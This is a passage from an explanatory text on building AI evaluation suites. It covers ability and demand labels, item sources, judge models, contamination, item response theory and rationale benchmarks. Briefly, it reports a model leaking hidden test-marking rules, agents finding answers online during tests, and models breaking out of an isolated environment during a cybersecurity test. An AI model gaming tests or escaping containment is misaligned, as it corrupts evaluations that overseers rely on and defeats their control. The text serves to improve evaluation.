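Evaluators can compare a model's ability profile with an item's demand profile. In the paper's example, a model with abilities (1, 2, 4, 2) is tested on an item with demands (0, 4, 1, 0). The bottom row below shows the result of applying the curve to each ability separately, with $k = 1$.

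| | Ability 1 | Ability 2 | Ability 3 | Ability 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's ability | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Item's demand | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Difference | +1 | −2 | +3 | +2 |
| Chance of success | 73% | 12% | 95% | 88% |

The model falls short only on ability 2, and this shortfall predicts and explains its failure. Extra strength in ability 3 doesn't help. Raising the model's level on ability 2 to 4 would lift its chance of success to 50%, and so would lowering the item's demand on that ability to 2.

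Combining these four numbers into one forecast is harder. Multiplying them gives about 7%, while their geometric mean is 52%, close to even odds of success. Zhou and colleagues tried several averages across all the scales, and these predicted success less accurately than a classifier trained on the same labels. Comparing profiles is therefore more useful for finding a likely cause of failure than for calculating its probability.

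### Atypicality, volume and guessing

Some features make an item easier or harder without changing how much of the intended capability it needs. ADeLe labels three of them so that evaluators can separate their effects.

Atypicality is how unlikely the item is to have appeared on the internet or in textbooks and tests. When atypicality is low, a model may have memorised the answer, in which case its score will overstate its ability. The label is a judgement of how familiar the item looks, so it cannot show that a particular model saw the item in training.

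Volume is based on the logarithm of the time a competent person would need to complete an item. Ten simple additions scored as one item are harder than one addition, although the arithmetic is no more advanced. Model A from the previous section gets 97% of single calculations right. If its errors are independent, it will get all ten right only $0.97^{10}$, or about 74%, of the time, so scoring them together would make its arithmetic look worse than it is.

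The third label, which the paper calls unguessability, is the percentage chance that a guess will be wrong. It is 75% for a multiple-choice question with four equally tempting options and close to 100% for a good open question. It isn't one of the 18 demand scales.

### What the labels showed about benchmarks and models

Zhou and colleagues looked for two faults in the 20 benchmarks. A benchmark lacks sensitivity if its items cover too few levels of the capability it is meant to test, and it lacks specificity if they also make large demands on other capabilities. TimeQA, TimeDial and TempReason, which test reasoning about time, covered only a narrow range of difficulty. A set of civil service exam questions meant to test logical reasoning also made considerable demands on most of the other scales. Most items in the collection needed no spatial reasoning and no modelling of other minds.

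The 2026 version adds profiles of 12 benchmarks that people cite as evidence about reasoning. GSM8K, a set of school word problems, is at the low end of the reasoning scales. GPQA, a set of expert-level science questions, requires extensive knowledge but mostly level-3 reasoning. Its harder subset, GPQA Diamond, requires more knowledge and slightly less reasoning than the full set. High scores on GSM8K or GPQA are therefore weak evidence of advanced reasoning.

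The labels can also explain results that seem to conflict. A 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained on the larger model's answers) scores close to the maximum on GSM8K. On OlymMATH, a set of olympiad-style problems, it scores 61.8% on the easy half and 13.3% on the hard half. The easy problems mostly need level-3 reasoning and the hard ones level 4, around where this model starts to fail.

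Zhou and colleagues apply the same approach to *The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 paper that reported models collapsing on larger versions of puzzles such as the Towers of Hanoi and concluded that the models could not reason. The labels suggest that adding discs mainly increases volume. Volume is a plausible explanation for the collapse, but showing that it was the cause would take an experiment that varied volume while holding the reasoning demand fixed.

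The team also built ability profiles for 15 models from the OpenAI, Llama and distilled DeepSeek families. Larger models scored higher on knowledge abilities. Models trained to reason at length before answering did better on logical and quantitative reasoning, identifying relevant information, and modelling other minds, though the last result is based on only about 300 items. In the Llama and DeepSeek families, abilities rose little between the second-largest model and the largest.

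The strongest of these older models, OpenAI's o1, answered 84.3% of the items correctly, so there are probably too few hard items to test current models well. The researchers acknowledge the shortage of items at level 5 and above, and propose a second set of rubrics to divide the top level into finer steps.

### Predicting success on unfamiliar tasks

If the labels describe what makes items hard, they should help predict whether a model will succeed on an item it hasn't been given. For each of the 15 models, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple random forest classifier on the 18 demand levels and the guessing measure. They compared it with a random forest that used word embeddings, numerical summaries of an item's words, and with a Llama model fine-tuned on the full text of the items.

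The table gives the AUROC and calibration error for each method. AUROC, called AUC in the previous section, is the chance that the method gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure. Calibration error is the average gap between the predicted probabilities and the actual success rates, so lower is better. The averages give more weight to the more accurate models.

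| Items to predict | Demand levels: AUROC / error | Word embeddings: AUROC / error | Fine-tuned Llama: AUROC / error |
|---|---|---|---|
| New items from familiar tasks | 0.839 / 0.011 | 0.805 / 0.032 | 0.840 / 0.043 |
| Tasks left out of training | 0.810 / 0.022 | 0.740 / 0.047 | 0.788 / 0.075 |
| Benchmarks left out of training | 0.747 / 0.037 | 0.480 / 0.114 | 0.692 / 0.121 |

On familiar tasks, the fine-tuned Llama separates successes from failures as well as the demand levels do, but its probabilities are less accurate. The demand levels are clearly better on unfamiliar material. Once the items have labels, training takes 4 seconds per model, compared with 300 hours for Llama. Using a model's overall accuracy, the figure most leaderboards publish, as the forecast for every item gives an AUROC of 0.5.

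An average AUROC of 0.747 still leaves many mistakes, and the figure varies between models. GPT-4o's AUROC fell from 0.882 on familiar tasks to 0.826 on unfamiliar benchmarks, while o1's fell from 0.853 to 0.710. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, reports about 88% accuracy on new tasks for models like GPT-4o. This appears to be the 0.88 AUROC for familiar tasks, and AUROC is not the percentage of predictions that are correct.

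With only the three confounds (atypicality, volume and guessing) as inputs, the classifier reached 0.742 on familiar tasks and 0.644 on unfamiliar benchmarks. So a good part of what makes success predictable on these benchmarks has little to do with the abilities they are supposed to test.

### Objections to the labels

Researchers derived the ADeLe scales largely from studies of human and animal minds, and a language model's abilities may not divide along the same lines. Zhou and colleagues accept that every such taxonomy reflects a culture, but they defend ADeLe by comparing it with other schemes on familiar tasks. Bloom's taxonomy, which teachers use to classify learning goals, reached an AUROC of 0.659, and a single rating of general difficulty reached 0.729. The best combination of the alternatives reached 0.765, against about 0.84 for ADeLe. This is good evidence that the scales are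 useful, but it doesn't show that they correspond to separate abilities inside a model. ADeLe also had an advantage because it used many more inputs.

*Beyond Scores* (2026) describes a more bottom-up method. A language model lists the abilities each item seems to need, then, with experts supervising, sorts them into a hierarchy. But the sorting follows school curricula and a version of Bloom's taxonomy, so the categories still come from human education.

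The scales also overlap. Learning and abstraction correlates above 0.8 with two others. Zhou and colleagues reply that the correlations depend on which benchmarks they chose, and that two scales are distinct if someone could write an item that is high on one and low on the other. That is reasonable for designers, who can write such items, but most of the scales add little to prediction. On unfamiliar benchmarks, a classifier reached 0.742 with the six most informative inputs and 0.747 with all 19. The most informative inputs differed somewhat between model families, so it would be risky to discard the others permanently.

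Errors by the annotating model are a more practical worry. When the team replaced GPT-4o with DeepSeek-V3, agreement with the human consensus fell only from 0.86 to 0.83, and AUROC on familiar tasks barely changed. The much smaller Llama-3.1-8B did worse, with agreement of 0.74 and an AUROC of 0.803. Shuffling the answer options of 200 multiple-choice questions also left GPT-4o's labels nearly the same.

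Using GPT-4o to label items may be circular when GPT-4o is also tested on them. The correlation between its labelling disagreements with people and its own wrong answers averaged −0.06 across the 18 scales, but ranged from −0.35 to 0.38. Some labels are wrong, such as one for a question about the results of fertilisation, where people rated the demand for applied science at 0 and GPT-4o rated it at 4. A company with 200 items can have people check every label, which removes most of this problem.

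ADeLe also assumes that more of an ability never hurts, and this is false of tendencies such as caution. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, use the example of a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5, so a very cautious model and a reckless one will both choose badly. The researchers therefore give each item a lower limit $b_l$ and an upper limit $b_u$, and multiply two S-shaped curves:

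$$P(\text{success}) \propto \frac{1}{1+e^{-k(\theta - b_l)}} \times \frac{1}{1+e^{-k(b_u-\theta)}}$$

where $\theta$ is the strength of the model's tendency. The product is high only when $\theta$ lies between the limits. In their experiments, capabilities and tendencies together predicted success better than either did alone.

### How the mix of items changes a ranking

Changing the mix of items can change which model ranks first. On the 300 items in the first section, model B beat model A 71% to 70%. If 60% of the items tested recall, 20% arithmetic and 20% instruction following, A would lead 74% to 70.6%.

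*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* measures this effect with 15 open-weight models. The researchers repeatedly drew tests of 1,000 items in four ways: at random, stratified by subject, in the proportions of a benchmark called MixEval, and in the proportions of Chatbot Arena, a website where people put questions to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. A model's accuracy varied with the mix by an average of 3.39 percentage points in English and 4.95 in Korean, enough to reorder models with similar scores but not to put a weak model at the top. Rankings by single subjects differed more, and 29.5% of model pairs changed places between science and the art and sports category.

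The mix of items can also change which model a company would choose. For an imagined English legal chatbot, the researchers selected law items that required reasoning and a freely written answer. Qwen3-30B came first on these items, while the larger Qwen3-Next-80B came first on the general mix.

### Comparing the items with real use

If the mix matters this much, designers need evidence of what people will ask. In the BenchHub comparison, 25.5% of the Chatbot Arena questions concerned the humanities and social sciences, compared with more than half in both MixEval and MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of academic subjects. Arena's visitors come partly to try out chatbots, so their questions are an imperfect guide to everyday use and a poor guide to any particular job.

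In *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) adapted the ADeLe method to 18 capabilities relevant to general work, covering memory, control of attention and planning, understanding of objects and space, and communication. They profiled six AI systems on labelled benchmark items, then asked 410 employees in six occupational domains how important each capability was to their work. Different work activities needed much the same core capabilities. The AI systems' performance varied more between capabilities than between model families, which suggests that the choice of task may matter more to an employer than the choice of supplier.

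Importance ratings don't measure the level of ability a job demands. An employee may rate memory as essential to a job that never needs more than level 2, and a model with an ability of 3 would then be good enough. Prunty and colleagues therefore offer their suitability scores as a way to choose tasks for a trial, and say that the scores cannot show whether a model meets a job's requirements. Labelling real examples of the work with the same rubrics would be more direct, but for most jobs no suitable collection exists. The homework company could make one, though, by collecting pupils' real homework, with permission, and labelling a few hundred pages. If many of those pages need level-3 reading, the 10 items at that level in its current set are too few.

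## Writing and selecting the test items

Once the homework company knows which cells of its grid are short of items, it has to fill them by writing new items or taking them from elsewhere. Either way, it has to choose an answer format, keep the items out of models' training data and decide which ones to use. These choices can change a score by far more than the 1 point that separated models A and B.

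### Where items come from

Items that subject experts write for the purpose fit the definition best but cost the most. The company could pay teachers to write word problems with the awkward numbers that school papers avoid. Existing exams for people are cheaper, and examiners have often tried the questions out on pupils. But exam setters had human weaknesses in mind, as AIME's easy numbers show, and past papers are often online. Older benchmarks have results for many other models, but they also have errors in their answer keys and questions that models may have seen in training.

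Language models can write items cheaply, and designers can ask for the specific ones they lack. Lelièvre, Mackintosh and colleagues (2026) generated questions about Kiswahili and English this way in *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark*. Their reviewers repeatedly found faults such as duplicates, questions that gave away the answer, and questions with more than one defensible answer. A model may also score higher on its own questions than other models do, so it is safer to use a generator that isn't being tested.

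When there are more candidate items than the suite can use, how designers sample them determines what the score measures. A random sample of real homework estimates performance on typical homework, but it may contain very few hard problems. A stratified sample takes a fixed number from each cell, and evaluators then weight each cell's score by how common the cell is in real homework. Suppose 90% of homework problems need level-2 reading and 10% need level 3, and the company tests 100 of each. A model that gets 95 and 60 right has a raw average of 77.5%, but its weighted score is 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 60, or 91.5%. The weighted score better predicts performance in ordinary use, while the 60% on level-3 problems shows where the model is likely to fail.

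### Answer formats and their errors

| Format | Scoring | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Software compares the chosen letter with the key, or compares the options' probabilities | Lucky guesses; clues in the options; letters that the software fails to read |
| Short answer | Software or a judge model checks a list of accepted answers | Correct answers missing from the list |
| Free response | People or a judge model apply a rubric | Inconsistent or biased judgments |
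| Task completion | Automatic tests check the result, such as whether a program works | Tests that reject valid solutions or accept bad ones; answers that the model finds during the test |

With four options, a model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest will score about 70%. Cues in the options, such as their length, can raise the score further. Lelièvre and colleagues told their generating model to keep the options within about 15 characters of one another and to check whether the right one stood out when the question was hidden. They also asked for wrong options that each match a mistake a real learner would make. Different mistakes can produce the same wrong answer. In Rosa's problem, a model gets 60 if it treats a fortnight as ten days, but also if it wrongly subtracts the 24 coins. If Rosa spends 30 coins instead, the second mistake gives 54, so the two mistakes lead to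 different options.

A model's score can be badly wrong if the scoring software fails to read which letter it chose. On the English benchmark, the software could not read 34 of Claude Sonnet 4.5's 137 answers. The model got 95 of the remaining 103 right. After a judge model read the other 34, the total was 129 out of 137, or 94%. Counting the unreadable answers as wrong would have given a score of 69%. Excluding unreadable answers can also inflate a score. Qwen3-1.7B's score fell from 53.6% to 48.9% once the judge had read the answers the software missed.

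### When a model marks the answers

Lelièvre and colleagues graded short answers by majority vote among three judge models, each from a different company. All three judges agreed on 97.0% of the Kiswahili answers and 92.1% of the English ones. The researchers also checked whether the judges favoured their own company's models by counting the answers that only one judge accepted, and found no meaningful effect.

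The three judges could agree and still be wrong, because they all had the same list of accepted answers and the same instruction to reject synonyms. If the list omitted a correct answer, all three would reject it. The team found some omissions because many models kept giving the same unlisted answer. A Kiswahili-speaking reviewer later found more.

A judge's verdicts can also depend on how its instructions are worded. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) therefore vary the judge's prompt and measure whether its judgments stay stable. In *Are We Testing Too Much?*, a survey of 119 papers, Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026) warn that a judge's average accuracy can hide local errors. For example, a judge that is right 95% of the time might make most of its mistakes on one capability.

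People can correct a judge model's scores by marking a random sample of the same answers. Suppose the judge accepts 80% of 1,000 answers. In a random sample of 100 of them, the judge accepts 81 and teachers accept 74. The judge's acceptance rate is about 7 points too high, so the corrected estimate is 73%. Evaluators should repeat this for each model and capability, because a judge may score one model too high and another too low. The correction also has sampling error, which is fairly large with only 100 answers.

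### Test items in the training data

Contamination happens when test items appear in a model's training data, so that the model can recall answers instead of working them out. It has become easier to demonstrate. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tests four base models, which have not yet been trained as chat assistants. The researchers gave each model some solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. They counted another test item as leaked only if it was absent from the input and the model wrote it out in full, with its answer.

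| Base model | HumanEval items reproduced | GSM8K items reproduced | Average score on 20 benchmarks | Average with reproduced items marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 80.1% | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 4.4% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 5.1% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 0.8% | 78.0 | 76.5 |

HumanEval is a set of programming problems. ERNIE wrote out several of them in their original order and copied a typo, which is hard to explain unless it had trained on the test. Of the four models, ERNIE has the highest unadjusted average and the lowest adjusted average.

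The adjustment is probably too harsh, though. ERNIE's GSM8K score fell from 91.2% to 17.2%, but these figures imply that it solved roughly 86% of the items it had not reproduced, compared with 92% of those it had. Some of the items it had not reproduced may also have been in its training data, so the 86% may overstate its ability. The adjusted score is best treated as a lower limit. A low reproduction rate also doesn't show that a model wasn't trained on the test items, because it may remember an answer without being able to recite the whole item.

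The hidden marking rules of task-completion tests can leak to the models being tested. One task in Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of agents that work through a computer's command line, is to write a harmony in the style of a Bach chorale. The task's instructions don't mention vocal ranges, but the hidden marking tests check four of them. When researchers had Kimi-K3.1-Pro list the instructions, its output included all four ranges. During normal work, its output included such hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor, Kimi-K3. A judge model counted these cases, so the exact numbers are uncertain.

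### How well the defences work

*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) distinguishes five routes of contamination, each needing a different remedy. Keeping the test private, the usual defence, blocks only one of them.

| What reaches the model | Example | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| The item itself | A public benchmark in a web crawl | Keeping the items private |
| The material behind the item | The published case report that a medical question describes | Items that combine several sources |
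| The outcome | The result of an event that the item asks the model to forecast | Events with no known outcome when training ended |
| The pattern | A familiar word problem with new numbers | Altered versions |
| An answer found during the test | A copy of the benchmark that an agent finds online | Isolation from the internet; reading the logs |

Lelièvre and colleagues publish only 20 items per language and hold back the rest, but those items may not stay private. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) uses a question set that its creator kept offline until publication, and warns that a clean benchmark may become partly contaminated within months. Testing a closed model also sends the questions to its developer's servers, so their privacy depends on how the developer handles customer data.

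Newly written items avoid, for a while, the problem of test items leaking into training data. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) reports that accuracy fell by up to 8% when researchers faithfully re-created GSM8K in 2024. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) describes a test in which models had to fill in a missing answer option word for word. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did this much less often on newly generated items than on existing benchmarks. This is good evidence that the wording was new to them, but the kind of problem may still have been familiar.

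Altered versions can reveal that kind of familiarity. The company could give Rosa stamps instead of coins, change the numbers, or add an irrelevant sentence about her brother's savings. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* compared 89 coding tasks with versions that had changed requirements or starting code. On the changed versions, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score fell from 75.8% to 62.5% and Kimi-K3.1-Pro's from 83.8% to 68.0%. The changed tasks may also have been somewhat harder, so the drops don't prove contamination. Angulo and colleagues recommend choosing the changes before any scoring and reporting both scores with their uncertainty.

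None of this stops an agent from finding answers during the test. Isolation helps, but in July 2026 models taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their isolated environment.

### Difficulty and discrimination

Contamination also makes items less informative, because a weak model that has memorised an answer looks the same as a strong one. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) describes this as a loss of discrimination, a term from item response theory. This theory estimates the difficulty of items and the ability of models together, from a record of which models answered which items correctly. Its two-parameter formula gives the probability $P$ of a correct answer:

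$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

Here $\theta$ (theta) is the model's ability, and $b$ is the item's difficulty, the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The discrimination $a$ sets how sharply the chance rises around that point, and $e$ is about 2.718. The scale has no natural unit, but statisticians usually put the average at 0. The language models in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) have abilities from about −3 to 3. ADeLe's curve has the same shape.

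For an item with $a = 1.5$ and $b = 1$ and a model with ability 0, the exponent is −1.5 × (0 − 1) = 1.5. Since $e^{1.5}$ is about 4.48, $P$ = 1/5.48, or 18%. The table compares this item with one of equal difficulty but with a discrimination of 0.3.

| Ability | Chance of success, $a = 1.5$ | Chance of success, $a = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 43% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 82% | 57% |

The first item separates the weaker model from the stronger one far better. How much an item helps to locate a model's ability is its Fisher information, which for this formula is

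$$I = a^2 P(1 - P)$$

The standard error of the ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total information. For a model with ability 1, the first item provides 2.25 × 0.25 = 0.56 units of information, so 20 such items reduce the standard error to 0.3. For a model with ability 4, which gets the item right 99% of the time, the same precision would take about 450 such items. To compare models, designers therefore choose items with high discrimination and with difficulties near the abilities of the models they expect to test. An item with discrimination near zero, or one that strong models fail more often than weak ones, needs checking because its answer key may be wrong.

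Li and colleagues use a third parameter for guessing, which raises the bottom of the curve from zero to the success rate of very weak models. Estimating each extra parameter takes more data. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, simulated 18,000 conditions based on six benchmarks. The estimation methods that could handle large benchmarks gave unreliable item values and rankings when there were few models or their abilities were unevenly spread. A company with answers from ten models can spot items that all of them pass or fail, but shouldn't put much trust in the exact value of $a$ for each item. Even this check requires each model's answers to individual items, which *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) calls for evaluators to publish in a standard form.

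### From 307 Kiswahili items to 135

The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark, which the organisation Fab AI published in November 2026, is a small example of the whole process. It tests whether models know the facts about a language that are needed to teach young children to read it. One question is how many consonant sounds the letters "dh" stand for in the Kiswahili word *fedha* (the answer is one). The questions are in English so that a model doesn't fail just because it reads Kiswahili badly.

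A language model listed the testable facts in curricula, teachers' guides and pupils' books, and merged them into a map of nine areas of language and seven school levels. It then wrote several questions per fact and checked them against rules, such as those for answer options. This produced 307 Kiswahili items. Ten models of widely varying ability answered them, and a selection program inspired by item response theory cut the set to 150. The program removed 85 items that all ten models had answered correctly, and another 72 to improve the balance of difficulty, discrimination, language area and school level. It kept items that no model answered correctly, so that a person could check whether the question or the models were at fault.

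The models came out in the same order on the 150 selected items as on all 307. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because every model got 85 of the 157 removed items right, and removing those could not have changed the order. As a more informative check, the team repeated the selection 45 times, leaving out a different pair of models each time. On average, a selected item was chosen again in 89% of the runs.

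Two experts then read the items in turn. The first, a specialist in teaching, dropped 12 and corrected 9. The second, a native Kiswahili speaker and expert in early literacy, dropped 3 more and edited 10, mostly to add correct answers missing from the list. So the reviewers rejected a tenth of the items that had passed every automatic check, and a single reviewer would have missed some of the problems. On the final 135 items, the best models score above 90%. Qwen3.5 9B, which is small enough to run on a phone or tablet, scores 51.9%, compared with 91.7% on the English version.

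The selection also reduced coverage by removing every item on pre-primary material and 80% of those on pragmatics and discourse, two groups that were already small. Easy items do little to distinguish two good models, but they show whether a model has the basics. A model may fail an item that ten others pass, and some of the 121 models the team later tested were very weak. Without easy items, evaluators could also miss an update that damages a basic skill.

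Dropping easy items also changes what the percentage means. A model that answers 200 of the 307 items correctly scores 65%. If it got all 85 easy items right and evaluators remove them, its score falls to 115 out of 222, or 52%, although the model has not changed. A better rule is to keep a few easy items in every cell, report them separately, and rank models on the harder ones.

### Testing with fewer items

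Lelièvre and colleagues were building a better test, so their shorter set did not need to reproduce the old percentages. Ling and colleagues distinguish this kind of repair from compression, which uses a few items to estimate the score on the full set. Compression is useful when developers test a model repeatedly during training.

Most methods choose items using earlier models' answers to them. *Scales++* (Bean, Seedat and colleagues, 2025) instead uses 16 of the ADeLe demand scales, so it works on a benchmark that no model has taken. It groups items with similar demands, tests the model on one item from each group, and weights each answer by the size of its group to estimate the model's score on the full benchmark. It then combines this estimate with a second one, from curves that relate the model's success to the demand levels. Labelling takes 16 model calls per item, whereas the methods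 it was compared with needed answers from about 300 models.

The next table shows the average error, in percentage points, of Scales++ and of simple random sampling in estimating scores on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a collection of six benchmarks with 28,659 items.

| Items used | Random sample | Scales++ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% (about 71) | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| 0.5% (about 143) | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| 1% (about 287) | 2.1 | 1.9 |
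| 2% (about 573) | 1.4 | 1.4 |

Careful selection has a clear benefit only for the smallest set of items. It helped more on Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder test, where Scales++ had an error of 3.5 points using 1% of the items, compared with 5.3 for random sampling. That comparison covered only six models.

Adaptive testing chooses different items for each model. ATLAS, a system by Li and colleagues, starts with an item of average difficulty and updates its estimate of the model's ability after each answer. It picks the next item at random from the five with the most Fisher information at the estimated ability, and stops once the estimate's standard error is small enough. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, it needed 41 of 5,600 items. The average error in its ability estimates was 0.157, on a scale where the models span about 6 units.

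To get this saving, Li and colleagues first needed answers from more than 3,000 models to estimate the item parameters. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) points out that new benchmarks and safety-critical tests may have no such data. It does exist for some safety tests: *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* used answers from 192 models to more than 5,000 safety questions, and found that 1–3% of the questions were enough to predict performance. Adaptive tests also have to run one step at a time, and choosing the most informative items for ranking models may leave whole cells of the grid empty. A suite with several capabilities would need a separate adaptive test for each, with a minimum number of items per cell.

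### Sets chosen on yesterday's models

A small set of items that works on today's models may fail on stronger ones. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) tested this on seven benchmarks in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*. They selected 10% of the items using 30 models, which they first drew from the same ability range as the models they wanted to test. They then drew the 30 only from the weaker half of all models and tested on the top 30% of models.

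| Method | Average error, similar models | Average error, stronger models |
|---|---|---|
| mRMR++, which picks informative items that don't repeat each other | 1.5 | 10.5 |
| gp-IRT, based on item response theory | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| Random sample | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Random sample with a statistical correction | 2.4 | 2.9 |

The method that was most accurate on similar models was far worse than a random sample on stronger ones. It had learned which items went with a high total among weak models, and that pattern, which a random sample doesn't rely on, evidently didn't hold for strong ones. Models from an unfamiliar family were much less of a problem, and the average error for mRMR++ stayed at about 1.5 points. Li and colleagues also report that their item parameters carried over reasonably well to newer models. The main risk therefore seems to be a large jump in ability, which is a common reason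 for testing a new model.

Developers can use a small set for frequent checks during training, but they should run the full set on any model that is clearly stronger than the models used to select the small one. They also need more items to compare models with similar scores. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) finds that small sets still can't reliably detect small differences, and Ling and colleagues say that separating close models may take almost the whole benchmark. An average error of 3 points would be tolerable when comparing models that score 50% and 80%, but too large for choosing between models that score 70% and 71%.

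## Marking the evidence a model should use

The items described so far test whether a model gives the right answer. If people mark the words in each item that justify the answer, a suite can also test whether the model relied on the right evidence. Researchers call the marked words a rationale. In Rosa's problem, the rationale would include "6 coins a day" and "14 days" but leave out the 24 coins she spends. Evaluators then run an attribution method, which scores each input word by its influence on the model's answer, and compare the highest-scoring words with the marked ones.

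A team at the Chinese company Baidu published an early design of this kind in July 2022. *An Interpretability Evaluation Benchmark for Pre-trained Language Models* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022) scores a model's answers and its reasons for them on the same items, in English and Chinese. The models it tested are long out of date, but later suites face the same design choices. Its results also show how easily people can misread such scores.

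### Five kinds of missing word

Each item is a sentence or short paragraph with a hidden word, which suits masked models such as BERT. The items cover five dimensions.

| Dimension | Example | Hidden word | English pairs | Chinese pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | An airline is repainting its fleet of 285 ___ | planes | 1,365 | 701 |
| Semantics | Austin has a total ___ of 703.95 square kilometres | area | 793 | 1,210 |
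| Knowledge | The country ___ lies directly east of Belgium | Germany | 295 | 300 |
| Reasoning | Broken glass stabbed the man's eyes, then he went ___ | blind | 300 | 300 |
| Computation | A 4-foot tree grows 5 feet a year and takes ___ years to reach 29 feet | 5 | 307 | 400 |

Most of the items come from older datasets. For knowledge and computation, the team replaced the question word in each question with the answer, then hid the answer. Three annotators judged whether each answer was the only good one, one of the three most likely, one of the five most likely, or none of these. The team kept an item only if all three annotators chose one of the first two options.

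They then produced the rationales in three steps:

1. Ordinary annotators marked every word they thought necessary for the right answer.
2. Senior annotators scored each rationale for sufficiency (could a person give the answer from these words alone?) from 1 to 3, and for compactness (are all the words needed?) from 1 to 4. A rationale passed with an average of at least 3 for sufficiency and 3.6 for compactness.
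3. Ordinary annotators corrected the rationales that failed, and the senior annotators scored them again. After three rounds, the team discarded any that still failed.

Since the top score for sufficiency is 3, one senior annotator's doubt was enough to send a rationale back. The compactness rule can penalize a model for using evidence as good as the evidence the annotators marked. In "Her two red ___ were barking loudly", both "two" and "were" show that the missing word is plural, so a compact rationale for "dogs" needs only one of them. If the annotators mark "two" and "barking", a model that relies on "were" and "barking" gets a lower score.

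Each item also has at least one reworded version, which gives the pairs in the table. Some versions change dispensable words, such as by adding "unfortunately" to the sentence about the man's eyes. Others replace an important word with a near-synonym, such as "stabbed" with "pierced", or change the sentence structure, such as from passive to active. The team assumed that none of these changes should alter how a model reaches its answer, and acknowledged that this assumption comes from human intuition.

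### Two ways to rank the words

All these models are transformers, in which each position in the text draws information from other positions, and attention weights set how much it draws from each. Shen and colleagues averaged the last layer's weights across its heads, which are parallel sets of weights, and ranked the words by how much the hidden position drew from them. This takes little computation, but by the last layer each position already contains information from the rest of the sentence, so a large weight on "barking" may reflect information that came from "loudly".

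The other method, integrated gradients, starts from the gradient, which is how much the answer's score would change if a word's vector changed slightly. A plain gradient can miss an important word because the score may already have levelled off. Suppose a word has strength $x$, from 0 for absent to 1 for fully present, and the answer's score is $1 - (1-x)^2$. The word raises the score from 0 to 1, but at $x = 1$ the gradient is zero. Integrated gradients instead averages the gradient along a path from an uninformative baseline $b$ to the real input $x$:

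$$S_i = (x_i - b_i)\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\nabla_{x_i}\, q\!\left(b+\tfrac{k}{m}(x-b)\right)$$

Here $q$ is the model's score for the answer, $x_i$ is the vector for word $i$, and $m$ is the number of steps. With the 100 steps that Shen and colleagues used, the word in this example scores 0.99, almost exactly its true contribution. Their baseline was a row of padding tokens, which models normally treat as empty space. Another baseline can produce a different ranking.

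### Scoring one sentence by hand

Token F1 measures plausibility, the match between a model's rationale and the human one. Precision $P$ is the share of the model's chosen words that people also marked, and recall $R$ is the share of the marked words that the model chose:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Suppose people marked "two" and "barking" in the sentence about the dogs, and an attribution method ranks the six visible words in the order barking, were, two, red, loudly, her. The evaluators must decide how many of these words to count as the model's rationale. Shen and colleagues multiplied the sentence's length by the average share of words that people had marked in that dimension. If the average is a third, the model's rationale is "barking" and "were". One of the two is right, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5. If the average is a half, "two" is added, and precision rises to 2/3,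 recall to 1 and F1 to 0.8, although the ranking is the same. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) avoids this problem by computing F1 with as many words selected as people marked in that item.

To measure faithfulness, Shen and colleagues compared the rankings for the original and reworded sentences. Their rank-consistency score, which they call mean average precision (MAP), takes the top word of each list, then the top two, the top three and so on, and averages the share of words in common. If $O_i$ and $W_i$ are the top $i$ words for the original and reworded sentences, and each has $n$ words,

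$$\text{MAP} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|O_i \cap W_i|}{i}$$

Suppose the reworded sentence is "Barking loudly were her two red ___", and its ranking is barking, two, red, were, her, loudly.

| Words compared | Words in common | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Top 2 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Top 3 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Top 4 | 4 | 1.00 |
| Top 5 | 4 | 0.80 |
| All 6 | 6 | 1.00 |

The shares add up to 4.97, so MAP is 4.97/6, or 0.83.

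The correlation score compares the importance values instead of their order. It is the Pearson correlation between the values $o_i$ in the original and $w_i$ in the reworded version:

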